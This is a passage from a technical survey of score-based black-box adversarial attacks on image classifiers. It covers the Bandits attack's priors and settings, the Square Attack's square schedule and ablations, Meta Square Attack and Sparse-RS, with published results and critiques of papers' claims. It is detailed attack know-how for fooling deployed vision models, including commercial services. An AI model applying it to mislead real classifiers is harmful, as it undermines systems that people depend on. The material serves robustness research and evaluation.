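4. Compute Δ = [J(x + hq₁) − J(x + hq₂)] / (hδ) · u. If J was higher on the q₁ side, Δ points along u, and otherwise it points the opposite way.
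5. Use Δ to update v.
6. Take a PGD step of size η on the image x, with v in place of the gradient.
7. Stop if the network misclassifies x.

With tiling, v and u have 7,500 entries, and the attacker copies each entry across its tile before changing the image. (The paper's pseudocode subtracts the two losses in the opposite order. Taken literally, that would lower J instead of raising it, so it is presumably a misprint.)

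The update of v depends on the norm. For ℓ2 attacks it is simple addition, v ← v + λΔ. For ℓ∞ attacks every entry of v must stay between −1 and 1, and Ilyas and colleagues use the exponentiated gradient update, which treats each entry separately. The attacker rescales the entry to p = (v + 1)/2, which lies between 0 and 1, and computes

p ← p·exp(λΔ) / [p·exp(λΔ) + (1 − p)·exp(−λΔ)]

before converting back with v = 2p − 1. One can read p as her confidence that the pixel value should go up. If an entry is at 0 and λΔ is 0.1, it moves to 0.10. An entry already at 0.9 moves only to 0.917 on the same evidence.

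The exponentiated update gives the running total from the ℓ2 version, squeezed into the range from −1 to 1. Each step multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by exp(2λΔ), so after any number of steps from v = 0, the entry equals tanh(λ·ΣΔ), where ΣΔ is the sum of all the measurements so far. The squeezing doesn't change any signs, and the ℓ∞ image step uses only the signs of v, so the choice of update affects the attack only through where it places the probes.

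### What the latent vector contributes

If J is nearly linear around x, the difference between the two losses is

J(x + hq₁) − J(x + hq₂) ≈ 2hδ⟨g, u⟩

The latent vector v cancels, leaving Δ ≈ 2⟨g, u⟩u, which is, up to a constant, an NES estimate from a single antithetic pair. So v does not improve an individual measurement. With the time prior alone, Bandits is close to NES with one pair per step and a running total that the attacker never resets.

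Ilyas and colleagues scale v to length 1 when they define the loss, but not in their pseudocode. If the attacker also scales q₁ and q₂ to length 1, the part of the gradient that lies along v cancels from the difference, so the pair measures only what v doesn't yet contain. The change in v also shrinks as v gets longer, so later measurements turn v less than earlier ones.

### Four settings that are easy to confuse

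An attacker must choose four sizes, which papers name differently. The original paper's table of settings uses η for both the latent learning rate and the probe size. *Simulating Unknown Target Models for Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks*, by Ma, Chen and Yong, uses δ for the probe size and τ for exploration. The table below gives the values from both papers.

| Setting | What it controls | Ilyas and colleagues, ℓ∞ | Ilyas and colleagues, ℓ2 | Ma and colleagues, ℓ∞ | Ma and colleagues, ℓ2 |
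|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration size δ | How far q₁ and q₂ are from v | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Probe size h | How far a query moves the image along q₁ or q₂ | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Latent learning rate λ | How strongly one measurement changes v | 100 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Image step η | How far the image itself moves | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1/255 | 0.1 |

Only the image step changes the picture that the attacker finally submits. The exploration and probe sizes determine where she measures, and the two images she queries are 2hδ apart. In the pseudocode, which doesn't use tiles, a typical pixel in each image differs from their midpoint by about 0.0002 with her ℓ∞ settings and about 0.0000002 with her ℓ2 settings. As with ZOO's probes, saving the queries as ordinary image files would erase most of the difference between them. The attack therefore needs a target that accepts unrounded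 pixel values and returns precise scores.

Ma and colleagues attacked smaller images than ImageNet's, which may explain some of the differences in the table. Even so, the hundredfold gap in the ℓ∞ latent learning rate suggests that these values don't carry over between targets. Ilyas and colleagues found theirs by grid search, and an attacker repeating the search on a commercial service would have to pay for every query. In *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, Moon, An and Song (2019) say that an advantage of their own attack, which doesn't estimate gradients, is that it doesn't need such settings.

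### What 10,000 queries buy

With a budget of 10,000 queries, Bandits can take up to 5,000 steps because it uses two queries per step. NES used 100 queries per step in the ℓ∞ experiments, which limited it to 100 steps, and 10 per step in the ℓ2 experiments, which limited it to 1,000.

These figures leave out the test for success. In the pseudocode, the loop runs until the network's top class changes, and the attacker has to query x itself to check this, because her two loss queries both go to displaced images. Ilyas and colleagues don't say whether they counted the test as a query. If it counts, a Bandits step takes three queries instead of two, and the budget covers 3,333 steps. For NES, an ℓ∞ step goes only from 100 queries to 101. Testing only every tenth step would add 5% to the queries Bandits uses, although the attacker may then overshoot the first success by a few steps.

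### Results on Inception v3

Ilyas and colleagues compared NES, Bandits with the time prior alone, and Bandits with both priors. They used 10,000 random ImageNet images and allowed 10,000 queries per image.

| Attack | Norm | Failure rate | Average queries, own successes | Average queries, images NES solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | ℓ∞ | 22.2% | 1,735 | 1,735 |
| Bandits, time prior | ℓ∞ | 11.6% | 1,781 | 1,214 |
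| Bandits, both priors | ℓ∞ | 4.6% | 1,117 | 703 |
| NES | ℓ2 | 34.4% | 2,938 | 2,938 |
| Bandits, time prior | ℓ2 | 30.4% | 2,690 | 2,421 |
| Bandits, both priors | ℓ2 | 15.5% | 1,858 | 999 |

In the ℓ∞ norm, the time prior halved the failure rate compared with NES but slightly raised the average number of queries. The average rose because it counts only successful attacks, and Bandits succeeded on harder images where NES failed. If Bandits also solved nearly every image that NES did, the additional images took roughly 6,000 queries each. On the images that NES solved, the time prior cut the average by 30%, and both priors together cut it by 59%.

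The body of the paper overstates these results. It states that Bandits with both priors fails six times less often than NES in the ℓ∞ norm and three times less often in the ℓ2 norm, but the table gives factors of 4.8 and 2.2. It also claims five times the query efficiency in the ℓ2 norm on images that NES attacked successfully, but the table gives a factor of 2.9. The abstract's claim of two to five times fewer failures is accurate.

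The queries used to test for success could matter more than these slips. If the reported counts leave them out, the ℓ∞ average for Bandits with both priors rises from 1,117 to about 1,680, almost level with NES at about 1,750. On the images that NES attacked successfully, it rises from 703 to about 1,050, still 40% below NES. Bandits' advantage in failure rate would also shrink by an unknown amount, because it would run out of queries two-thirds of the way to its 5,000th step.

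### What the comparison isolates

The comparison isolates the effect of tiling fairly well, because the paper lists the same settings for both versions of Bandits apart from the added tile size. Tiling reduced failures from 11.6% to 4.6% in the ℓ∞ norm and from 30.4% to 15.5% in the ℓ2 norm. The published code, *blackbox bandits* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Madry, 2018), has separate switches for NES and tiling, but neither it nor the paper reports a result for the two together. The results therefore don't show how much tiling would help an attacker who doesn't reuse earlier estimates.

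The effect of memory is harder to isolate. The change from NES to Bandits with the time prior lets the attacker keep her estimate, but it also gives her more settings to tune and, in the ℓ∞ norm, fifty times as many image steps. The number of steps may matter, because in the ℓ2 norm, where Bandits had only five times as many steps as NES, the time prior lowered the failure rate by just 4 percentage points. But more steps alone probably wouldn't have been enough. Ilyas and colleagues chose 100 queries per step for NES by grid search, so NES presumably did worse with fewer. The attacker most likely needs memory to benefit from steps that use so few queries, because a direction estimated from a single pair of queries is almost pure noise.

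Ilyas and colleagues also ran NES and Bandits (with both priors) on two other classifiers, ResNet-50 and VGG16, without retuning the settings. In the ℓ∞ norm, Bandits failed on 3.4% of images on ResNet-50 and 8.4% on VGG16, compared with 10.4% and 10.5% for NES. In the ℓ2 norm, the two attacks had nearly the same failure rate on ResNet-50 (9.7% for Bandits and 10.1% for NES), but Bandits failed more often on VGG16 (17.2% against 11.6%). They nevertheless conclude that Bandits consistently outperforms NES.

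On VGG16 in the ℓ2 norm, Bandits averaged 594 queries per success, against 1,244 for NES. But on the images that NES solved, Bandits averaged 1,219 queries, about as many as NES, because it succeeded quickly on most images but failed on the rest. The 1,219 must include those failures, presumably counted at the full 10,000 queries, since given the two failure rates, Bandits' successes alone could average about 690 at most.

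The obvious possible explanation is the settings, which Ilyas and colleagues tuned for Inception v3. NES also kept its Inception v3 settings, but it has fewer that could be wrong. Without a run retuned for VGG16, we can't tell whether the priors fit that network less well or the step sizes were wrong for it. The distinction hardly matters to an attacker facing an unfamiliar model, who would also have to start with settings chosen for another network.

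### When the carried-over vector goes stale

A running total weights all pairs equally, so the pair from 500 steps ago counts as much as the latest one, even though it measured the gradient at a different image. If the gradient turns by 90 degrees after 1,000 steps, the attacker needs another 1,000 steps, or a fifth of her budget, before the new measurements carry as much weight in v as the old ones.

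How quickly old measurements lose their value depends on more than the 0.9 similarity between successive gradients. If that similarity compounded, the gradient from 22 steps ago would have a cosine similarity of only 0.1 with the current one. Without tiles, no weighting of past pairs could then give v a cosine similarity above about 0.004, well below the 0.014 of a single NES estimate from 100 queries. But Ilyas and colleagues tracked the similarity between v and the true gradient on 100 images and reported that both versions of Bandits did better than NES, so part of the gradient must last much longer than 22 steps.

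The ℓ∞ ball may help explain this. With a radius of 0.05 and steps of 0.01, a pixel value reaches its limit after five steps in the same direction and stays there until the corresponding entry of v changes sign. As measurements accumulate, fewer signs change at each step, so the image hardly moves and its gradient hardly changes direction. Ilyas and colleagues measured the figure of 0.9 on NES trajectories, where each step's direction is almost unrelated to the last and the image keeps moving.

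Long steps shorten the life of an estimate. Cheng, Wu and Zhu (2021), in *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms*, quantify this for smooth functions. Let C be the squared cosine similarity between an estimate and the gradient it was made for, and D the squared similarity between that same estimate and the next gradient. If the attacker takes a fraction r of the best step size for the function, then

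D ≥ (1 − r)²·C

At a tenth of the best step size, the old direction keeps at least 81% of its squared similarity. At the full step size, this lower bound falls to zero, because the step may reach a point where moving further along that direction no longer helps. The result assumes steps proportional to the measured slope, but Bandits steps have a fixed length, so it is only a guide here.

Cheng and colleagues analyse a method, History-PRGF, that deals with staleness by checking the old direction. At each step the attacker spends one query measuring the slope along her previous estimate. She also measures the slopes along q random directions perpendicular to it, and then combines all of them in proportion to their slopes. The expected squared cosine similarity of the new estimate with the gradient is

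D + (1 − D)·q/(d − 1)

If the old direction has become useless, D is zero and the attacker has wasted one query, but she keeps the direction's full value if it is still good. A Bandits attacker never measures the slope along v separately, so she can only wait for new pairs to outweigh the old ones. The method can use any direction as the prior, including one from a surrogate model.

Cheng and colleagues tested History-PRGF in targeted attacks on 500 images of handwritten digits. With a step size of 0.2, it needed a median of 484 queries, compared with 777 for the same kind of estimator without memory. When they halved the step size, the median rose only to 572 with memory but more than doubled, to 1,596, without it. Memory thus greatly reduced the number of extra queries caused by a badly chosen step size. They didn't include Bandits in this comparison. A digit image also has only 784 unknowns,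 so it isn't clear how much of the gain would carry over to ImageNet.

More recent theory concerns how the attacker should use a prediction of the gradient. Wang and colleagues subtract the slope that the prediction implies from the slope they measure and estimate only the remainder, so the noise shrinks as the prediction improves. With two loss values per round, their regret bound depends on the total squared error of the predictions rather than on the number of rounds, T. They prove that no method can benefit in this way with one value per round, since the worst-case regret is still at least of order √T even if the total error grows more slowly than T.

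One can put the measured similarity into Wang and colleagues' two-value bound. If the attacker knew the previous gradient exactly and its length didn't change, a cosine similarity of 0.9 would leave a squared error of 0.2‖g‖² per round, compared with ‖g‖² for an attacker with no prediction. The bound would shrink to √0.2, or about 45%, of its former size. A real attacker knows the previous gradient only roughly and would gain less. Wang and colleagues also bound the regret against a moving target, and that bound grows with the distance the target travels. Their proofs assume convex losses and they ran no attacks, so this may help attack designers but doesn't yet show that Bandits can be improved.

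Whether successive gradients are similar depends on the path of the attack. *Boosting Decision-Based Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Gradient Priors* (2023) reports the same measurement for HopSkipJump, a label-only attack, on 50 ImageNet images. Successive gradients were not very similar in the first 50 steps, then became steadily more so. A label-only attacker usually starts far from the original image, so her early steps are large. The paper's method therefore reuses only information from images nearer the original. A score-based attacker stays inside the ε-ball throughout, which is probably why she can reuse her estimates from the beginning.

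## Random search with square patches: the Square Attack

Random search, which Rastrigin introduced in 1963, needs no gradient estimate. The Square Attack, by Andriushchenko and colleagues, is a random search in which each proposal shifts the colours of a square patch.

### Random search

The attacker keeps a current image x̂ and its margin loss. She then repeats these steps:

1. Draw a random change δ from a distribution she chose beforehand.
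2. Query x̂ + δ.
3. If the margin is lower than before, make x̂ + δ the current image. Otherwise discard it.

Every proposal starts from the best image so far rather than being sampled afresh from the ε-ball. Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2025), in *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, trace the same rule to an early evolution strategy, (1+1)-ES, in which one parent produces one offspring and the better of the two survives. Fu and colleagues model score-based attacks as a loop of this kind in which a generator supplies the candidates, and in random search that generator is just a probability distribution.

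Some papers state the acceptance rule differently. In Dashtbani and colleagues' version, the attacker accepts a change when it lowers the true class's score. Testing the margin is safer, because a change that lowers the true class's score by 0.05 and its nearest rival's by 0.10 satisfies their rule but leaves the attacker further from success.

Each proposal uses one query, which also tests whether the attack has succeeded, because the attacker queries the image she would submit. A Bandits attacker may need a third query per step for that test. Random search also has no probe size to tune. However, the attacker uses only whether the margin rose or fell, and she keeps no information from rejected proposals.

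How well the search works therefore depends almost entirely on the distribution of δ. Rastrigin drew his changes uniformly from a sphere of fixed radius. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, which has 150,528 values, such a change is nearly perpendicular to the gradient. If the loss were linear, half of these changes would lower the margin, but only slightly. If the loss curves upwards, the curvature can outweigh this small decrease, so fewer than half succeed.

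### One step of the ℓ∞ attack

For an image 224 pixels wide and ε = 0.05, the attacker first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, she adds either 0.05 or −0.05 to each of the three colours, chosen at random. Andriushchenko and colleagues had found that convolutional networks are particularly sensitive to such stripes. Against VGG-16-BN, their attack took a median of one query, so the stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the images.

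If the stripes fail, the attacker repeats these steps:

1. Take the side length of the square from a fixed schedule.
2. Choose a position at random from all those where the square fits inside the image.
3. For each colour, draw a random sign and add 2ε or −2ε to that colour at every pixel in the square.
4. Clip each value to within ε of the original and to the range from 0 to 1.
5. Query the result, keep it if the margin is the lowest so far, and stop if the margin is negative.

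The changes in the third step are 2ε because the image is already at the limit. Suppose ε is 0.05 and a stripe has raised a pixel value from 0.40 to 0.45. Adding −0.10 takes it to 0.35, the opposite limit. Adding 0.10 takes it to 0.55, and clipping returns it to 0.45. Whatever the square contained before, it now has a single colour shift, one of eight possibilities (two signs for each of three colours). A later square can overwrite an earlier one, so the attacker can undo a bad choice. If a square lands in an area that already has the shift she drew, she can see that nothing would change and draw again without using a query.

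Saving an image rounds its values to whole brightness levels, which also affects these large changes less than the probes in ZOO or Bandits. A value that switches from one limit to the other moves by about 25 levels, so rounding makes little difference.

The ℓ∞ ball is a box, and an image in which every value has moved by exactly ε is one of its corners. The Square Attack tries only corners, except where a value is too close to 0 or 1 to move the full distance. If the loss were linear across the box, some corner would be optimal, because the best choice for each value would be to move as far as possible in the helpful direction. Real losses are not linear, so the lowest margin may lie inside the box, where the attack doesn't search. But Andriushchenko and colleagues observed that successful ℓ∞ perturbations usually have nearly every value at its limit. Because it searches only corners, the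 attack has to choose only a sign for each value and doesn't need a step size.

### The schedule of square sizes

The schedule starts with squares that cover a share p of the image. For an image w pixels wide, the side of each square is the whole number nearest to √(p·w²). With a budget of 10,000 queries, p halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 steps. The table shows this schedule for a 224-pixel image with p = 0.05 at the start. Its last column is the number of proposals in each stage multiplied by the share of the image that one square covers.

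| Steps | Share of the image, p | Side in pixels | Proposals covering an average pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5% | 50 | 0.5 |
| 11–50 | 2.5% | 35 | 1.0 |
| 51–200 | 1.25% | 25 | 1.9 |
| 201–1,000 | 0.63% | 18 | 5.2 |
| 1,001–2,000 | 0.31% | 13 | 3.4 |
| 2,001–4,000 | 0.16% | 9 | 3.2 |
| 4,001–6,000 | 0.08% | 6 | 1.4 |
| 6,001–8,000 | 0.04% | 4 | 0.6 |
| 8,001–10,000 | 0.02% | 3 | 0.4 |

Over the whole budget, an average pixel falls inside about 18 proposed squares, two-thirds of which have sides of 9 to 18 pixels. The smallest squares, proposed in the last 2,000 steps, would cover only 36% of the image even if none overlapped.

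Most attacks on undefended networks end long before that, with a median of 11 queries on ResNet-50. For images that took longer, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that the margin fell gradually, with few large drops from a single square. A smaller ε makes the later stages more important. At ε = 4/255, less than a third of the usual radius and too small for a person to notice, the median rose to 213 queries on ResNet-50 and was 391 on Inception v3. The attack still failed on only 0.3% of images for ResNet-50 and 5.4% for Inception v3.

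The initial p is the attack's only free setting. Andriushchenko and colleagues tried values from 0.0125 to 0.4 on ResNet-50. The attack never failed, and it averaged fewer than 140 queries at every value. A wrong guess for an unfamiliar network therefore does less harm than it would with the four sizes in Bandits.

The attacker must know her query budget in advance, because the schedule of square sizes scales with it. Yatsura, Metzen and Hein (2021), in *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attack planned for 500 queries therefore differs from the first 500 queries of a longer one. After 450 queries on a 224-pixel image, the squares are 3 pixels wide in a 500-query attack and 18 pixels wide in a 10,000-query attack.

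### The ℓ2 version

An ℓ2 constraint limits the combined size of all the changes, so once the attacker reaches that limit, she can strengthen the change in one place only by weakening it in another.

The attacker starts with a 5 by 5 grid of patches, scaled so that the whole change has length ε. At each step she chooses two square windows of the same size at random. She removes the existing change in one window, restoring the original pixels. In the other, she adds a new pattern to the existing change, then scales up the change in that window so that the whole change has length ε again.

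For example, suppose the squared length of the change in one colour channel is 0.5 in the first window and 0.3 in the second. Clipping to valid pixel values has left 0.6 of the squared allowance unused, which the three channels share equally, so this one receives 0.2. The attacker sets the change in the second window to zero and gives the new change in the first a length of √(0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 1. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that the total length of the change is then exactly ε again, before any further clipping.

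The new pattern has two halves with opposite signs, each strongest at its centre and fading towards the edges. This imitates known ℓ2 perturbations, which tend to concentrate large changes on a few pixels. On ResNet-50 with ε = 5, the attack took 616 queries on average and failed on 0.7% of images. Using a pattern with a single centre raised the average to 650. Giving each pixel of the pattern an independent random sign raised it to 1,050 and the failure rate to 3.3%. The starting pattern mattered less here than in the ℓ∞ version, with averages between 616 and 696 queries.

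### The argument for squares

Andriushchenko and colleagues justify the square shape by how a convolutional network processes an image. The first layer slides small filters across the pixels and, at each position, sums the products of the filter's weights and the pixel values under them. If every pixel under the filter changes by at most ε, the sum changes by at most ε times the total of the weights' absolute values. This maximum is lower if the patch covers only part of the filter.

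The attacker doesn't know the weights, so she wants a patch that completely covers as many filter positions as possible. A rectangle of a by b pixels contains

(a − s + 1)(b − s + 1)

positions of an s by s filter, provided the filter fits. With 16 pixels and a 3 by 3 filter, a 4 by 4 square contains four positions. A 2 by 8 strip contains none, because the filter is wider than the strip. The paper proves that, for a fixed number of pixels, a square or the shape nearest to one contains the most positions.

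For large patches, the proposition hardly favours squares over rectangles. A 3 by 3 filter fits in 2,304 positions inside a 50 by 50 square and 2,254 inside a 25 by 100 rectangle of the same area, only 2% fewer. The proposition does favour both shapes over scattered pixels, where the filter may not fit anywhere.

The ceiling is also hard to reach because each pixel's change must have the right sign for the filter weight applied to it, but the attack gives the whole patch one sign per colour. Inside the patch, the response in each colour therefore changes by ε times the sum of the filter's weights for that colour. In a filter that detects edges, this sum is close to zero, so the filter responds mainly along the border of the patch, where the patch covers only part of the filter's window. A large change in the first layer also need not lower the margin. Andriushchenko and colleagues offer the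 proposition as intuition, and their experiments are better evidence for squares.

### Networks without sliding filters

Vision transformers are a newer family of image classifiers. A typical one cuts a 224-pixel image into 196 blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and applies the same weights to each, instead of sliding a small filter across every pixel. A 50-pixel square at a random position contains between four and nine complete blocks. From step 1,001 the squares are 13 pixels wide, too small to contain a complete block. The counting argument would favour squares aligned with the blocks, but the attack doesn't align them.

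Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the Square Attack on three networks with dilated convolutions, whose filters have gaps between the pixels they cover. The attack succeeded on every image, with averages of 48 to 86 queries, which was similar to its performance on ordinary networks. They took this as a sign that the attack also works on more recent architectures. But a dilated filter still slides across the image, so the result doesn't extend to transformers.

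Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021), in *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*, tested transformers and convolutional networks on 1,000 ImageNet images with a set of attacks that included the Square Attack. They concluded that transformers were more robust to norm-bounded attacks. Architecture may not explain the whole difference, because their plain transformers had also trained on a larger version of ImageNet and their convolutional networks had not. *Query-Efficient Hard-Label Black-Box Attack against Vision Transformers* (2024) describes a later finding that transformers are not necessarily more robust and react strongly to changes in individual blocks.

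That sensitivity could make localized patches effective against transformers for a reason unrelated to filters. Aldahdooh and colleagues compared networks but not patch shapes. Settling the question would require attacking a transformer with squares, rectangles and scattered pixels in turn, as Andriushchenko and colleagues did with ResNet-50.

### What the convergence result covers

Andriushchenko and colleagues also prove that a form of random search converges. They assume a smooth loss, meaning that its gradient can't change faster than some constant rate B. For such a loss, a proposal δ changes L by at most ⟨∇L, δ⟩ + (B/2)‖δ‖². The attacker rejects any increase, so if the proposals average to zero, the expected fall in the loss at each step is at least

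½·E|⟨∇L, δ⟩| − (B/2)·E‖δ‖²

The first term is the gain from the slope, and the second is the most that curvature can take away. When the attacker makes smaller changes, the gain shrinks in proportion to their size, while the curvature term shrinks with the square of their size. Small enough changes therefore make progress on average until the gradient vanishes. If the attacker takes T steps with changes proportional to 1/√T, the smallest expected gradient length over those steps is at most of order 1/√T, so cutting this bound to a tenth takes 100 times as many steps.

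The proof needs one more condition. Whatever direction the gradient takes, the proposals must have some overlap with it on average. The squares that the attack actually uses fail this condition. Suppose the gradient alternates between +1 and −1 from pixel to pixel, like a checkerboard. A square with an even side then contains equally many of each, so a patch of one sign has an inner product of exactly zero with the gradient. (The formula in the paper's appendix, (−1)^(kl) for row k and column l, is a misprint. It doesn't produce a checkerboard, and the exponent should be k + l.)

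The condition does hold for a variant in which each pixel and colour in the square has its own random sign, and the square can wrap around the edges of the image. Even then, the theorem covers a different procedure, one with no ε-ball or clipping. That procedure requires ever smaller changes, whereas the attack keeps each change at full strength and shrinks the patch. Many networks also have losses that aren't smooth. The margin may still be positive where the gradient vanishes, in which case the attack has failed. The theorem supports accepting only improvements but gives no success rate for 10,000 queries.

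### Why one sign per colour works better

The variant with the guarantee, which uses independent signs within a patch, is slower in practice. Suppose that, for one colour in a 50 by 50 patch, every component of the gradient has the same size and sign. A patch of one sign adds up all 2,500 effects, either for or against the attacker. With independent signs, most of the effects cancel, typically leaving about 50. The attacker rejects harmful proposals, so she benefits when the effects are larger in both directions, and here a single sign makes them about 50 times as large.

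The advantage would reverse on a checkerboard gradient. Real gradients are far from uniform, but they tend to be similar at neighbouring pixels, as the Bandits attack assumes, so they are closer to the favourable case.

### Testing the choices one at a time

Andriushchenko and colleagues changed these choices one by one in attacks on ResNet-50, using 1,000 ImageNet images, ε = 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries. "Scattered" means as many pixels as the square contains, chosen at random across the image.

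| Pixels changed | Random signs | Starting pattern | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | One per pixel and colour | Vertical stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered | One per pixel and colour | Uniform random | 393 | 132 |
| Scattered | One per colour | Vertical stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | One per pixel and colour | Vertical stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Square | One for all colours | Vertical stripes | 129 | 18 |
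| Rectangle | One per colour | Vertical stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | One per colour | Uniform random | 91 | 26 |
| Square | One per colour | Random squares | 90 | 20 |
| Square | One per colour | Horizontal stripes | 83 | 18 |
| Square | One per colour | Vertical stripes | 73 | 11 |

The largest single gain comes from putting the changed pixels next to each other, which cuts the average from 401 queries to 153 when the signs are independent. Sharing a sign across pixels saves only 15% when they are scattered but halves the average when they form a square, as would be expected if the gradient is similar at neighbouring pixels but not at distant ones. Sharing one sign across all three colours as well raises the average from 73 to 129, so the colours evidently need separate signs.

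The comparison between rectangles and squares doesn't isolate the effect of shape, because the rectangles also vary in size. To draw a rectangle, Andriushchenko and colleagues multiplied each side of the square by an independent random number from an exponential distribution with mean 1. The average area is the same as the square's, but half of the rectangles have less than about 40% of that area. The difference between 93 and 73 may therefore come partly from size.

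The vertical stripes reduce the median more than the average. When the attack changes scattered pixels with independent signs, the stripes cut the median from 132 to 48 but slightly raise the average. They fool the network almost immediately on many images but help little on the difficult ones.

These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, since the full attack averaged 72 queries over ten runs with different random seeds, with a standard deviation of 2. But every version in the table succeeded on all the images, so the experiment measures speed on a network that is easy to attack. It doesn't show which design choices would affect whether the attack succeeds on a more robust network.

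The Square Attack estimates no gradient, but its proposals are based on prior knowledge about gradients. The corners of the ball are the right places to search if the loss is roughly linear, and single-colour squares suit a gradient that varies slowly across the image. Bandits makes the second assumption too, but its tiles have one size and fixed positions, while the squares can fall anywhere and shrink during the attack. The stripes instead exploit a known weakness of convolutional networks.

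### Learning the schedule

The schedule of square sizes and the uniform choice of colours are guesses that worked. In their Meta Square Attack, Yatsura and colleagues replaced them with two small trained neural networks. One chooses the size of the next square from the number of queries used so far and the share of recent proposals that succeeded. The other chooses the colour from the same kind of information. The position remains uniformly random.

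They trained both networks on a single image classifier whose gradients they could compute. This was a ResNet18 trained on adversarial examples for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32-pixel images in ten classes. Each training update favoured proposals that would most improve the loss at the next step, ignoring later steps. Once trained, the networks need only scores from the target.

Yatsura and colleagues then attacked 16 robust CIFAR-10 classifiers. For each budget, they compared the result with the better of two hand-made schedules, the original and AutoAttack's. The table gives the average reduction in robust accuracy, in percentage points.

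| Query budget | Further reduction in robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 500 | 4.29 |
| 1,000 | 3.87 |
| 2,500 | 1.63 |
| 5,000 | 0.38 |

At 5,000 queries, the learned attack was slightly worse on at least one classifier. A good schedule speeds up the attack, but an ordinary one does nearly as well given enough queries. Training on attacks of only 1,000 queries may also contribute to this result.

Most of the gain came from learning the size of the squares. On one classifier with a budget of 500 queries, the learned sizes lowered robust accuracy from 80.6% to 76.9%, and the learned colours added nothing. The size network shrinks the squares more slowly while many proposals are succeeding, whereas fixed schedules can't adjust to the success rate. After training, the colour network chose the shifts that make a patch lighter or darker overall about 18% of the time each, compared with 12.5% under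 uniform sampling.

The same two networks also worked on ImageNet without further training. Against an undefended ResNet-50 with 500 queries, they reduced robust accuracy to 2.9%, compared with 8.8% for the original schedule. On Inception v3, they did better than the original schedule at 500 queries (10.2% against 16.6%) but slightly worse at 5,000 (1.3% against 1.0%). The gains were larger in targeted attacks, where 5,000 queries against ResNet-50 reduced robust accuracy to 12.1% instead of 34.4%. The original schedule therefore leaves the most room for improvement when the task is harder and the query budget is small.

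### Changing only a few pixels: Sparse-RS

Random search needs only a way to sample permitted changes, so it also works under constraints where gradient methods fail. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses it for attacks that may change only k pixels but may give them any colour. The attacker keeps a set of k pixels, with each colour value set to 0 or 1. At each step she restores some of them to their original values, replaces them with the same number of new pixels in random extreme colours, and keeps the swap if the loss falls. The number of pixels swapped shrinks over time, as the squares do in the Square Attack.

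When this attack could change k = 50 pixels, about 0.1% of a 224×224 image, and make 10,000 queries, VGG-16-BN misclassified 98.2% of 500 ImageNet images and ResNet-50 misclassified 95.8%. These figures include images that the networks misclassified without any attack. The best white-box attack under the same pixel limit, a version of PGD, reached 87.0% and 81.2%. Knowing the gradient helps less here because the attacker has to choose a set of pixels and can't move gradually from one set to another.

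Croce and colleagues also calculate how many queries such a search needs in a simple case, a linear classifier with d inputs that are each 0 or 1. The attacker wants k inputs that are all among the m most useful, and exchanges one at a time. The expected number of queries is less than

(d − k)·k·(ln k + 2) / (m − k)

For d = 150,528, k = 50 and m = 5,000, the bound is just under 9,000 queries, while measuring every input separately would take about 150,000. Random search needs fewer queries here because the attacker accepts a good set of inputs rather than the best one. If she needed her 50 inputs to be among the best 100, the bound would be about 890,000, and random search would lose its advantage.

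The same framework can place a visible patch anywhere on the image. The attacker alternates between moving the patch and changing its contents, and can use the Square Attack to make those changes. With 20 by 20 patches and 10,000 queries, this combination succeeded on 85.6% of images against VGG-16-BN, compared with 87.8% for Patch-RS, a version that Croce and colleagues designed for patches. For a single patch that has to work on many images, the Square Attack did slightly better than Patch-RS (72.9% against 70.8%), but its results varied between runs by more than this difference.

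### Targeted attacks and recent variants

*RobustBlack* (2024), which tests black-box attacks against current defences, lists as one of the Square Attack's shortcomings that it may be inefficient for targeted attacks. The Square Attack's original experiments support this only for the ℓ2 norm. In targeted attacks on Inception v3, the ℓ2 version failed on 33.5% of images with a limit of 60,000 queries, a higher failure rate than either of the other attacks tested. The ℓ∞ version succeeded on every image within 100,000 queries, with a median of 2,859.

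For targeted attacks, Andriushchenko and colleagues replaced the margin loss with the cross-entropy loss, which depends on all the scores and falls as the target class gains probability. The margin loss compares the target class only with its strongest rival, which can differ from one step to the next, and they suspected that changes aimed at different rivals were cancelling each other out.

More recent attacks also search without gradients but change what the attacker searches over or how many candidates she keeps. Roith and colleagues replaced the single current image with a group of 50. Each image moves partly at random and partly towards a weighted average of the group that favours the images closest to success. They searched over coarse 50 by 50 patterns and attacked 10,000 ImageNet images. Against Inception v3, the method failed on 1.5% of them and took 417 queries on average when it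 succeeded. That is about twice the Square Attack's average on the same network, although the two experiments used different images. In targeted attacks on ImageNet, the method did worse than the others in their comparison.

*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) applies the squares to a diffusion model's latent representation instead of the image. This representation is the compressed array of numbers from which the model generates a picture. The attack starts with the usual p of 0.05. A square no longer produces a flat patch of colour, because the model converts the altered numbers into a picture. The argument about filter positions doesn't carry over directly, since the classifier's input doesn't contain the square itself.

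## Searching over signs and fixed directions

An attacker can also fix a list of possible changes in advance, such as reversing the shift in one block of pixels, and use queries to decide whether to keep each change based on its effect on the loss, as in random search. In the ℓ∞ norm, the best-known attacks of this kind search only the corners of the ε-ball.

### Why the corners

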